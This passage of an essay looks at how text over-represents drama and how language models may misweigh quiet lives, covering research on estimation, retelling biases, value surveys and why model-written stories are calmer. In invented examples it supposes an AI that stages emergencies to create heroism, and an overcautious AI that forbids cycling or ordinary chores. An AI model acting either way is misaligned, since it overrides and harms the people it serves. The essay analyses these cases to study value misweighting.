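In the last of these, 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI as the main cause. A model might have learned this from fiction, since machines turning on their makers is the standard plot of stories about AI, but it could also have learned it from the many AI researchers who worry about the same thing. The event has no known frequency, so nobody can say whether 10% is an overestimate.

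Models have probably memorised national death rates, so a test based on them would measure recall instead of estimation. *OpenEstimate* (2025) addresses the same problem with facts such as the share of Americans who have diabetes. It calculates new statistics from large datasets by adding conditions, such as a particular age group, so that models have to estimate. The same method would work for homicides and heart attacks, and for evenings at home if a suitable survey exists.

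### What models keep when they retell a story

A model might know how common something is and still pass on the dramatic parts of a story more often than the dull ones. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested this with a version of the telephone game. They asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, then to shorten the result, and then to shorten that version too. They ran five experiments with material that earlier researchers had used on people, and registered their predictions in advance.

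One story, about a young woman flying to Australia, included good details, such as a move to business class, and bad ones, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold. ChatGPT kept a larger share of the bad details than of the good ones, by about 12 percentage points. The story also mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, who could have been helping her or stealing from her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted ambiguous details like this negatively.

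The gap was much wider for threats. In reports on products such as a new running shoe, ChatGPT was about 52 percentage points more likely to keep warnings about dangers such as sprained ankles than other information. It was only about 7 points more likely to keep statements that were merely negative, such as one about the shoe's smell, than neutral ones.

The shoe experiment is weaker evidence of a preference for danger than its size suggests, because the report was meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the shoes, and a good summary would therefore mention the ankles. The flight is a cleaner test because knowing about a cold is no more useful than knowing about an upgrade.

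Acerbi and Stubbersfield attributed the biases to the training text, in which bad news had survived more often because people prefer it. That is plausible, but they could not test it. The biases could also come from post-training, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human ratings and raters may prefer summaries that mention problems. Each experiment used only five chains, one wording of the request and the version of ChatGPT from January 2023.

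Later researchers ran longer chains. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through 50 retellings by six models and measured properties such as toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and how positive the wording was. For each property they fitted a line:

final value = *a* + *b* × initial value

If *b* is close to 0, the chains end in much the same place wherever they start. Perez and colleagues found that the pull towards a common end point was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom. Further training could also move the end point, so what survives a retelling depends on more than the pretraining text.

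In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, 100 times in a row. Retelling weakened the emotional language, especially morally charged negative emotion such as outrage. Readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals but felt less when reading them.

Another of their experiments used a news article about renovating libraries, with 26 details marked in advance. On average, only about nine remained. Names and places tended to be kept, while quotations, qualifications and supporting evidence disappeared.

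These findings don't necessarily contradict ChatGPT's tendency to keep bad news, because the researchers measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which facts remained, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the strength of feeling in the text. A model could keep every death in a report of a fire and remove all the grief. The models, stories and instructions also differed, so nobody can yet say whether newer models still have this tendency.

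### Correcting for what goes unwritten

A learner that knows its text is skewed could try to correct for the skew. In their last experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants that newspaper coverage is uneven and that memorable events can distort estimates, then asked them to avoid the resulting mistakes, but they couldn't. Knowing that homicide gets too much coverage doesn't help much without knowing by how much.

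If a corpus contained everything people wrote, dividing the number of accounts by the mention rate, which is the average number of accounts per event, would give the number of events.

Suppose such a corpus contains 100 reports of crises and 50 accounts of quiet evenings. Crises have a mention rate of 0.5, so people write about half of them. Quiet evenings have a mention rate of 0.001, so people write about one in a thousand. The estimates are

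crises: 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200

quiet evenings: 50 ÷ 0.001 = 50,000

The text has two crises for every quiet evening, while the corrected figures have 250 quiet evenings for every crisis.

This works only if the rates are right, and a tiny error matters far more when the rate is tiny. The next table shows both rates with the same error added.

| Error in the assumed rate | Estimated crises | Estimated quiet evenings |
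|---|---|---|
| −0.0009 | 200.4 | 500,000 |
| −0.0005 | 200.2 | 100,000 |
| None | 200 | 50,000 |
| +0.0005 | 199.8 | 33,333 |
| +0.0009 | 199.6 | 26,316 |

An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point can multiply the estimated number of quiet evenings by ten while barely changing the estimated number of crises. Chance variation in the count matters much less. If the accounts are independent, a count of 50 would typically vary by about seven, which changes the estimate by only 14%.

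A rate as small as one in 1,000 is hard to measure. A researcher could ask volunteers to record their evenings, then check how many they also wrote about elsewhere. In 1,000 quiet evenings, she would expect to find one such account, but the probability of finding none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Finding two instead of one would halve her estimate of the total number of quiet evenings. To measure the rate to within about 10%, she would need roughly 100,000 quiet evenings. She would also have to count quiet evenings directly, which the correction was supposed to make unnecessary.

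When the rate is zero, the method fails completely, because the number of accounts is zero however often the event happens, and zero divided by zero has no definite value. In the 184 days of the Oregon newspaper, 19 of the 41 causes of death never appeared. Smallpox killed no Americans in a year and diabetes killed about 39,000, but both had a count of zero, so no calculation from those counts could show which disease killed more people.

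Surveys avoid this problem because they cover everything, including what nobody would otherwise write down. *XChoice* (2026) uses a sample of 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey, who spent an average of 578 minutes a day on sleep and personal care, 266 on leisure and 247 on work. A model that has learned these figures can estimate fairly well how much of life is uneventful. But the survey data is grouped into only these three categories and "other activities", which don't record whether people enjoyed what they were doing.

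A developer might also apply the correction to the training data, by showing the model each crisis report twice and each quiet evening a thousand times. The totals would then be right, but the model would probably memorise the same 50 evenings. Those evenings would also be unrepresentative, since something about each one made a person want to write it down. The developer can't repeat an evening like Joan's, with her soup and her quiz show, if nobody has written about one.

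## Whether a learner can tell what matters from what gets written about

People rarely write about ordinary evenings with their family, which they take for granted, or about tying their shoes, which hardly matters. A model that learns from text therefore finds little about either. Even a perfect count of how often both happen wouldn't show that most people would give up a great deal to keep the evenings.

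### Two reasons for silence

Gordon and Van Durme suggested that people write more about what they value and less about what they expect. A simple formula shows why these effects are hard to separate. Suppose the mention rate *r* of an event is the product of how unexpected it is, *u*, and how important it is, *v*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

*r* = *u* × *v*

Real writers follow no such neat rule, and the numbers in the table are invented.

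| Event | Unexpectedness | Importance | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evening with one's family | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Finding a sock inside out | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A family breaking up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A shoelace snapping | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The evening is a hundred times as important as the sock, but both have the same mention rate. A learner given only the mention rate has one equation with two unknowns, so it can't tell which event people care about more.

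The learner could judge importance better if it also knew how expected each event was. Tying a shoe is about as expected as an evening at home, so if its importance is 0.01, its mention rate would be 0.00001. A learner that knew the two were equally expected could divide the evening's mention rate by the shoe's and correctly conclude that the evening mattered a hundred times as much. Surveys of how people spend their time would give it some idea of what is expected on a normal day.

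But people keep quiet for other reasons too. A couple may not write about their happy marriage because it is private, or because they would sound smug. The formula has no term for these reasons, so it would count their silence as evidence that the marriage didn't matter much.

Interruptions give better evidence of how much a routine matters. When a routine breaks down, it is no longer expected, so *u* rises to about 1 and the mention rate comes close to the importance. People write a great deal about families breaking up and very little about snapped shoelaces. A learner could therefore judge a routine's importance by how much people write when they lose it. Running water, sound sleep and breathing would all rank high on this test.

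The test's weakness is that it measures how bad it is to lose something, which may differ from how good it is to have it. A model might learn from a million accounts of divorce that divorce is terrible, and still learn little about the ordinary evenings of the marriage. Orwell's complaint that people can describe happiness only by contrast applies here too. The test also misses everyday good things that fade too slowly for anyone to report the loss, as when two neighbours who used to walk their dogs together gradually stop.

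### When people say what they value

Some writers state outright what they value. If a widower writes that he most misses doing the crossword with his wife, a learner doesn't have to infer what he values from word counts. Dilemmas are another good source, because people who have to choose between two things often name a good they would normally take for granted.

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 dilemmas posted on four Reddit advice forums, one about careers, one about friendship, one for men and one for women. Each dilemma had two options, with benefits and drawbacks for each. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name the main value behind each option in one to four words. When one poster was choosing between moving to a city and staying in a small town, it labeled the city "Fulfillment" and the town "Stability". Two of the researchers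 checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%.

Quiet goods such as stability and security came up often. On the careers forum, the most common conflict was between stability and growth. On the men's and women's forums it was between security and respect, and on the friendship forum it was between security and connection. Text therefore contains many explicit judgements about the worth of an uneventful life.

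The people who make these judgements are still an unusual group, since people rarely ask Reddit for advice when their lives are going well. Stability appears in the data mainly when someone is thinking of giving it up. Direct statements of value can be skewed in the same way as reports of events. Someone writing about the best day of their life will probably choose a wedding or a birth, even if most of their happiness comes from ordinary days.

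What a model learns doesn't have to match what its text says, as Liu and colleagues found with the colours of objects. But people agree much more about the colour of a banana than about how much adventure a good life needs.

### Two lives of a hundred hours

An invented example shows how much can depend on whether a learner can tell what matters from what gets written about. Life A has 100 quiet hours, each worth 1, for a total of 100. Life B has 90 quiet hours, five heroic hours worth 10 each and five catastrophic hours worth −10 each. Its total is 90 + 50 − 50, or 90, so A is slightly better.

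Now suppose a system has learned from dramatic text and multiplies the value of heroic hours by *g* and of catastrophic hours by *h*. Life A has neither, so its score stays at 100. The score for B becomes

90 + 50*g* − 50*h*

| Goods multiplied by | Harms multiplied by | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 90 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 100 | 105 |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 190 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | −10 |

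If the system exaggerates goods and harms equally, it still ranks the lives correctly, however large the exaggeration. The ranking depends on the difference between *g* and *h*. Life B overtakes A when *g* exceeds *h* by more than 0.2, for example when the system exaggerates the goods by 30% and leaves the harms alone.

Equal exaggeration is harmless here only because the heroic and catastrophic hours cancel out. If each catastrophic hour were worth −9, the true total for B would be 95, still below A. Tripling both kinds of hour would raise it to 90 + 150 − 135 = 105, so the system would wrongly choose B.

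The direction of the error determines what a powerful system would do. Replacing two quiet hours with one heroic and one catastrophic hour makes a life worse by 2, but a system using the weights that multiply goods by 5 and harms by 3 would score the change as an improvement of 50 − 30 − 2, or 18. It would therefore keep making this replacement until no quiet hours were left. A life of 50 heroic and 50 catastrophic hours would score 1,000, although its true value is zero. In practice, such a system might stage emergencies so that people could be brave in them.

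The opposite error is to give harms too much weight, which makes a system overcautious. Suppose an hour of cycling is worth 2 and an hour indoors is worth 1. One hour of cycling in 20,000 ends in a serious crash, worth −10,000, which takes an average of 0.5 off each hour. Cycling is still worth 1.5, more than staying indoors. A system that multiplied harms by 5 would take off 2.5 instead, score the ride at −0.5 and prevent cycling, even if its estimate of the accident rate were exactly right. Such a system might not let Joan, the retired bus driver, heat her own soup, whereas the first system would have her estranged brother turn up every night.

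### Whether an eventful life is a better one

The example assumes that a heroic hour is worth ten quiet ones. Nobody can say that a real system overweights drama without knowing the right weight, and writers and philosophers have disagreed about how much a good life resembles a good story.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued in *Serious Stories*, a blog post from January 2009, that the best story and the best life "will be produced by different criteria". As a child he couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters, just as he wanted them to go well in life. He overcame this when he learned from the novelist Orson Scott Card that stories are about people's pain. Most people's lives lack the dangers found in fiction, such as assassination attempts, and don't seem emptier for it.

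He wondered why the greatest stories are nearly all tragedies. Perhaps human beings are built so that intense pain is much easier to produce than intense pleasure. Writers also have to make every feeling about ten times as strong as in life to convey it through words on a page, and they may not be able to exaggerate happiness enough.

If writers amplified everything tenfold, *g* and *h* would both be 10, and a learner could correct for this by dividing by 10. But if they can amplify pain more than joy, *h* will be larger than *g*, and a system that took stories literally would lean towards locking up bicycles.

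Yudkowsky also considered the opposing argument that a world in which nothing goes wrong has no stories worth reading, and that people may not want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about. He answered in part that stories may need striving more than pain. In the end he favoured a future that still had broken hearts but none of the suffering that destroys people, though he admitted he might just be afraid of a world so unlike this one.

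In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman gave a reason to think that events can matter in a way that adding up hours doesn't capture. He imagined one life that begins with a deprived childhood and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins blissfully and slides into misery. Suppose both contain the same good and bad moments in a different order, so that the decades score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the first life and the reverse in the second. Both lives add up to 21, but most people would think the first one better.

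Someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of its good and bad moments could say that people who prefer a life that improves tacitly assume that pleasures and miseries are more intense in adulthood. Velleman doubted this, because people asked to explain their preference would be more likely to say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. He also thought it odd that, on the summing view, a biographer who had covered only the first fifteen years would already have to count them as a permanent gain or loss, which is not how anyone reads a biography.

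Velleman held that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not simply that later years count for more. In one of his examples, a person has ten bad years of marriage and then many happy ones, either because the marriage matures or because the person divorces and marries someone else. Even if both versions feel equally good from day to day, Velleman thought the first was better, because the bad years become the foundation of the happiness instead of being wasted.

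If he is right, the totals for Life B leave something out. Five catastrophic hours that prompt five heroic ones might make a better life than the same hours with the heroism first. A learner might also get something valuable from stories, since they record in detail how one event led to another.

Velleman's view gives much less support to drama itself. He wrote that the rising life is better in the sense that it is the story of a better life, not in the sense that it is a better story to tell. A marriage that slowly improves has a good shape, but it might contain nothing a novelist could use.

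In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson rejected two claims popular in several academic fields: that people naturally experience their lives as stories, and that they need to do so to live well. He described himself as Episodic, meaning that he doesn't think of his present self as something that existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. He remembers falling out of a boat and the water rushing up at him, but he has no sense that it happened to the self who is remembering it. He contrasted Episodic people with Diachronic ones, who do feel that their present self existed in the distant past, and argued that both can have good lives.

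An Episodic life can be exciting, since someone can live from day to day and spend the days racing motorcycles. Strawson argues against requiring a life to have a plot, but his argument has little bearing on how much excitement a life should contain. He also relied heavily on his own experience. *Spectator to One's Own Life*, a reply to him, objects to this and argues that a person with no sense of continuing through time would probably be psychologically fragmented and lack integrity.

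Diachronic people may write most memoirs and therefore dominate the text, though this is less certain given that Strawson's examples of Episodic writers include Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Iris Murdoch.

In *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, Amy Berg made a more direct case for humdrum lives. One of her examples is a man who takes up pottery, drops it, perhaps takes it up again, and never gets very good. This makes a poor story, with no tension or climax, but the pottery may be one of the best things in his life. In another example, Sasha wins a free trip to anywhere and decides he would rather see Argentina, even though he has been interested in Albania for years and going there would make his life more coherent.

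Berg also explained Velleman's marriage example differently. The couple who work through their problems learn from them, and this wisdom may be what makes their lives better, whether or not it fits into a story. One could object that Berg's own examples concern hobbies, and that coherence might still matter in a marriage or a career. Berg answered with a young science teacher who always picks the option that best fits his work. He tutors in the evenings, reads about bioethics and makes friends at a chemistry group. Each choice is sensible, but together they push him towards a one-dimensional life.

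These writers disagree mainly about whether the order and connection of events matter. None of them thinks people should live like characters in thrillers, and someone could accept Velleman's side and still want a very calm life.

### What people say they want

*The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire* (Oishi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which 3,728 people in nine countries chose one of three lives as their ideal.

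| Ideal life | What it offers | Share who chose it, by country |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | Comfort, enjoyment and stability | 49.7% to 69.9% |
| Meaningful | Fulfilment and purpose | 14.2% to 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | Varied, interesting experiences that change one's perspective | 6.7% to 16.8% |

The happy life was the most popular in every country. The psychologically rich life was least popular in Singapore and most popular in Germany, where about one person in six chose it. In a separate study, the researchers asked 1,611 American adults what they regretted most, and about 28% said that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer. So more people may regret missing interesting experiences than would choose a life full of them.

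A psychologically rich life doesn't have to be dramatic. The researchers' examples include Renée, the poor and solitary widow in Muriel Barbery's novel *The Elegance of the Hedgehog*, who gets most of her adventures from books. The happy option also had an advantage, because few people will reject happiness. Some who chose it may have cared about the enjoyment but not the stability.

Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen (2022) came closer to asking about drama in *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*. They had 707 Swedes rate, from 1 to 10, how important it was for their lives to fit each of four descriptions. A life that was "happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable" averaged 7.68. One that was "psychologically rich, eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising" averaged 6.46, the lowest of the four but above the middle of the scale. The two ratings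 were almost uncorrelated, so people who wanted a comfortable life were about as likely as anyone else to want an eventful one.

These Swedes had answered advertisements on Facebook, so they may not be typical. Each description also combined five qualities, and a respondent might have liked "interesting" but hated "dramatic".

An eventful life comes with mixed emotions. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* (Oishi and Cha, 2026), a study of 435 people, found that satisfaction and a lack of regret best characterised a happy life. The emotions that distinguished a psychologically rich life included thrill, compassion and grief. People who want such a life seem to accept some harms along with the goods, much as in Life B.

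The surveys support giving quiet goods a large weight and eventful ones a smaller but real one. They don't supply numbers for the formula. If 10% of people choose a psychologically rich life, interesting experiences may not deserve 10% of the weight, because someone who chose the happy life might still want to climb a mountain once a year.

### How models rate gains and losses

Experiments can partly settle whether *g* is larger than *h* in real language models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested ten models, nine post-trained and one base. They told each model that it had a 50% chance of winning or losing some amount between £0.20 and £12, then asked how it would feel about the result, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers show how a model connects outcomes with words for feelings, but they are not evidence that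 it feels anything.

In the main condition, each amount came in a separate prompt, so the model had nothing to compare it with. Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the ratings,

strength of feeling = *β* × amount^*ρ*

with separate values for gains and losses. Here *β* sets the overall strength of the ratings, and *ρ* sets how fast they grow with the amount. If *ρ* is 1, twice the money produces twice the feeling.

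Eight of the nine post-trained models had a larger *β* for gains than for losses. The gap was widest for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which rated wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale and losses of the same size about halfway down. The ninth model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more intensely than gains up to about £2, and gains more intensely above that. People given the same task rate gains and losses about equally.

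The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same pattern without post-training, with average ratings of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg therefore suggested that pretraining text contributes. A model that learns what outcomes are worth from how people talk about them could pick up the cheerfulness of the language and miss that bad events usually affect people more than good ones. Post-training might also contribute, since the people who rate answers tend to prefer agreeable, positive language.

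Marks and Vollberg call for comparing the emotional statistics of a corpus with the ratings of a model trained on it, but nobody has done this yet. They treat their own base-model result as preliminary. It comes from a single model, which the provider withdrew before they could repeat the test with corrected prompts.

The asymmetry largely disappeared when the models had to choose between a sure amount and a gamble. Researchers measure loss aversion with *λ*, which equals 1 when gains and losses carry the same weight and is higher when losses carry more. Estimates are around 2 for people and ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 for these models, so most of the models gave losses about the same weight as gains or slightly more.

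The models' ratings and choices may differ because a choice always compares at least two outcomes, rather than because the models value things differently when they rate and when they choose. Comparison also changed the ratings. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The preference for gains vanished in one and became a slight preference for losses in the other. A system that scores human lives one at a time could therefore make errors that it would avoid by comparing them.

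Oddly, the isolated ratings also hardly grew with the amount, which matters more for drama. For the base model *ρ* was about 0.07, so a £12 win would rate only about 1.3 times as high as a 20p win, although it is 60 times as large.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model treated hours of life as this one treated money. A heroic hour worth ten quiet ones would count as about 1.2 quiet hours, and a catastrophic hour as about −0.9. Life A would score 100 and Life B about 91. The model would choose Life A, which is the better life, but it would also accept a catastrophic hour in exchange for a single quiet one.

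Taking this literally would be rash, because £12 is too little to change anyone's life. A small win already scores close to the maximum of 50, so a large one couldn't score much higher, and the models might use the scale differently if the outcomes included a rescue or a death. Marks and Vollberg themselves recommend testing scales without an upper limit and subjects other than money.

Fairness is one such subject. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared the emotions that people and four models reported in a game about dividing money. All four models reported more negative emotion than people did after an unfair division, and all but GPT-3.5 reported more positive emotion after a fair one. OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded people by about 26 points on negative emotion and 21 on positive emotion. That looks like exaggeration of both harms and goods, but slightly more of harms, whereas Marks and Vollberg found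 a tilt in the opposite direction.

### How models weigh stability against excitement

There seems to be no published study of how language models weigh contentment against excitement or heroism in a human life. The nearest is the Reddit research. Chen and colleagues gave the dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is a leading model any longer, and had each model pick one of the two options. They grouped the values behind the options into four broad kinds and calculated how often each kind won against each of the others:

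*R*ᵢⱼ = times the model chose value *i* over value *j* ÷ dilemmas in which *i* and *j* conflict

The overall score for a value was the average of its three winning rates.

In all three models, "Exploration & Growth", which covers novelty, independence and personal development, ranked above "Security & Stability". "Benevolence & Connection", which includes care and commitment, ranked last. For someone choosing between an exciting job abroad and a dull one near their parents, these models would tend to recommend the job abroad.

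This fits the worry that models undervalue companionship and routine, but Chen and colleagues compared the models only with one another. Without human scores for the same dilemmas, we can't tell whether the models favour growth too much. People who post on Reddit about leaving a safe job may already want to leave it, and a good adviser might take that into account. Exploration and growth are also milder values than heroism.

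*STONIC* (2026) found contrary evidence when it profiled models on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of ten basic human values. In one profile, security ranked second, while stimulation, which covers excitement and novelty, ranked sixth. Post-training had no consistent effect on either. Security scored higher after post-training in six of 13 comparisons with base models, and stimulation in seven.

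The two studies used different situations, which could explain why they disagree. Advice forums are full of people wondering whether to make a change. *STONIC* treats the choice of scenarios as part of what its profiles measure.

Models also have preferences about their own work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then do it. The models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. But disliking tedious tasks doesn't imply a low opinion of quiet human lives, since many people who hate filing still love routine.

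A more useful method is to compare how much weight a model gives different parts of life with what people report. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) had four models estimate survey respondents' life satisfaction, then compared the factors behind those estimates with the factors that correlated with satisfaction in the real answers. All four models gave too little weight to how free people felt. All except Claude gave too much weight to education, which makes only a modest difference after accounting for income, work and marriage. Models can therefore misjudge how much ordinary parts of life matter. The same comparison would work for safety, companionship and excitement if a survey had asked about them.

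Researchers could directly test how a model values drama by asking it how many quiet hours a person should give up to have one heroic hour, and how many to avoid one catastrophic hour. In the invented example, the right answer to both is ten. A model that answered 50 for the heroic hour and 30 for the catastrophic one would have the weighting that leads to staged emergencies. The reverse answers would indicate the weighting that leads to locked-up bicycles. Nobody knows the right answers for real lives, so the researchers would have to ask many people the same two questions, including people who never write anything down.

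## Why stories written by language models are calmer than human ones

Chatbots tend to write stories with less anger, fewer tragedies and more predictable endings than human authors do, even though language models learn from text that contains far more murder and heartbreak than life does. Post-training is probably the main cause, because base models continuing the same human stories seem to write more conflict than the human authors did.

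### Happier films and small-town festivals

The early evidence comes from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), Tian, Huang and colleagues collected Wikipedia's plot summaries of 819 recent, little-known films. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre and opening situation, with the names changed, and asked it to write its own plot summary. Trained readers then marked the turning points in 440 of the summaries and classified how the main character's fortunes changed.

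GPT-4 set up its plots at the same pace as the human writers, but the major setback and the climax came too early, and it often dealt with them quickly. Its plots were less emotionally intense than the human summaries, and the gap grew from the midpoint onwards. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human plots but only 1.3% of GPT-4's, while stories of steady improvement made up 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's. The human plots all came from produced films, so they were probably more dramatic than most stories people write.

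Rettberg and Wigers asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was only "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. In the usual American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her hometown. She learns that a drought or a property developer threatens it, organises an event that brings the community together, and decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, forest spirits often warn of the threat. In one story for Ghana, the main character revives a village by holding a festival and teaching people the traditional dances.

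Romance made up about a quarter of the self-published books used to train OpenAI's early GPT models, but it is almost absent from these stories.

### Replaying forty stories from the middle

The most detailed test, in *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave newer models stories whose characters were already in trouble. It used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese scripts for short dramas, all with characters whose goals conflicted. The researchers stopped each story between 50% and 70% of the way through, hid the rest, and checked that none of the tested models had memorised the text.

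A language model used the part of each story before the stopping point to write a persona for each main character, covering personality, relationships, secrets and goals. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then each replayed all 40 stories, for a total of 240 replays. In each replay, one of the six played all the main characters, while another model decided who acted next, worked out the consequences and played the minor characters. No model had a plot to follow. A further model ended the replay when it judged that the characters had settled the central conflict or all their goals, or that nothing had changed for two rounds.

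A judge model scored the replays and the authors' own continuations at five points, rating mood, how much was happening, how warm the characters' relationships were, and how close the central tension was to being settled, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The score for settling the tension rose by about three points on average in the authors' versions, while no score moved by as much as one point in the replays. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. The author had her accept, and the script ends with an engagement two years later, but in all six models' replays she neither accepted nor refused.

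Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Another 118 reached a standstill, and 102 ran out of rounds or time while the story was still moving. On a scale applied to both groups, 98% of the originals finished with the tension settled or nearly settled (a score of 6 or 7), compared with 44 replays, or 18%. This is a fairer comparison than the one Zhang and colleagues make between the seven replays and the 39 of 40 originals that resolve their central tension, because a story can resolve its tension without anyone achieving a goal.

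An unresolved story isn't always calm. The English replays ended more quietly than the originals, but the Chinese replays ended busier and about three points darker in mood. Most of the Chinese scripts end warmly, so a replay that stalls halfway through a family quarrel never reaches the reconciliation.

### How hard a character pushes

The characters might have stalled because of their personas or because of the model playing them. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues identified 3,846 points where a character made a consequential choice. At each point, they removed the persona but kept the character's name, location, memories and the story so far, and had the model choose again. A judge model placed both actions on a five-step scale. The examples in the table are invented and use Joan, the retired bus driver whose estranged brother wants her to sign away their mother's house.

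| Step | What the character does | What Joan might do |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Gives way | Signs because he shouts at her |
| Hold | Waits or avoids acting | Says she will think about it |
| Press | Pursues a goal by ordinary means | Offers to buy his half |
| Oppose | Openly resists someone | Refuses and tells him to leave |
| Cross | Uses force, threats, theft or deception | Hides the deeds and says they are lost |

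The judge also read the persona and the situation, without seeing the action, and named the step that fitted the persona. It could also accept a neighbouring step. The main analysis covered 2,824 choices, all by characters whose interview answers during the story still matched their personas.

Without the persona, the model did something the persona allowed at about three-quarters of these choices. It pushed less hard than the persona called for at about one choice in six, and harder at about one in ten. In one story, a girl called Sela is trying to bring water back to a town that has pumped its lake dry. With her persona, she investigated and confronted people, but without it the model waited or approached them carefully.

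Knowing the persona didn't always lead the model to act on it. Isolde, a character in another English story, puts her own supremacy above morality, and she said so in every interview. But when her persona called for force, she backed off, as the model did without the persona.

This caution has limits. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 80% of the time. Even without the persona, the models wrote the crossing 66% of the time, so they were evidently willing to write threats and theft. The published shares also imply that characters with personas fell short of what the persona called for at about 7% of choices and went beyond it at about 10%. They often pressed on when the persona called for waiting or giving way. Actions therefore drifted towards the middle of the scale, not just downwards. Labelling errors could produce some of this drift, since no action can rank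 below "yield" or above "cross".

A model's caution can still matter if it comes at the moment the plot depends on. But characters fell short only about once per replay on average, which seems too rare to explain why so few stories reached an ending.

### Characters without an author

The stalling may come partly from the simulation itself. Labov's storytellers chose the most reportable event and worked backwards from it, as a novelist can, but the characters played by models moved forward one action at a time without knowing where they were heading. Real disputes can also drag on for years when people act this way.

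Zhang and colleagues didn't have people play the same characters under the same rules, so nobody knows whether people would have stalled too. They also used the same models throughout to run the world and decide when a replay was over. When three of the researchers classified 60 endings by hand, they often disagreed with one another and with the model.

Removing the personas did not help the stories develop. GPT-5.5 also replayed all 40 stories with no personas from the start. In these replays, less happened, the tensions were even further from being settled, and no story ended with a goal achieved.

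GPT-4 wrote each of its film plots from beginning to end, so a missing author can't explain them. These plots also reached the climax too soon, rather than never reaching it.

### Guessing the ending

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured narrative tension by how hard it is to predict a story's ending. After each sentence, from a tenth of the way through, a model wrote 100 possible endings. A second model counted how many failed to match what the author actually wrote:

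tension at a sentence = endings that don't match ÷ 100

Suppose a reader has reached the quarrel between Joan and her brother. If 70 of the 100 predicted endings have them make up, and the story does end that way, the tension at that point is 0.30. A story's score is the average over all the sentences measured.

The researchers compared this measure with EQ-Bench, a popular test in which Claude Sonnet 4 marks stories out of 100 on 22 criteria. The criteria include the quality of the prose but not tension.

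| Stories | Average tension | Tension in the last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Written in supervised workshops | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| Self-published on the website StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| By ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The judge sensibly ranked professionals above amateurs, but it ranked the models' stories above those of every human group. The models had written these in a single attempt, while *New Yorker* authors typically revise for months. If developers used a judge like this to score stories during training, they would reward polished stories with predictable endings.

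A story can be tense in this sense without much happening. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a man walks a woman home and looks round her small flat. With 91% of the story gone, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong, although nobody had been hurt or threatened. The models' low scores therefore mean that their endings are easy to guess, not that their stories contain less violence. A story can also be hard to predict because it is incoherent. Five expert readers rated the tension of six stories, and their ratings broadly agreed with the measure, though six stories is a very small sample.

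Models can write more tension than they usually do. Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan each scene, including what to reveal and what to hold back. The average tension of its stories rose from 0.606 to 0.749, close to the *New Yorker* figure, and the tension in their last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340. Tian and colleagues made machine-written plots more suspenseful by including turning points in the prompt.

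### Before and after post-training

If the calmness came from the pretraining text, base models would write calm stories too. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Narrative Flattening* (2026) with an Olmo 3 model from the Allen Institute, which publishes versions from each stage of training. They cut 3,023 *New Yorker* stories at four points and had each version continue them. A program then labelled every sentence with its main emotion.

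| Main emotion of the sentence | Human authors | Base model | After training on example answers | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
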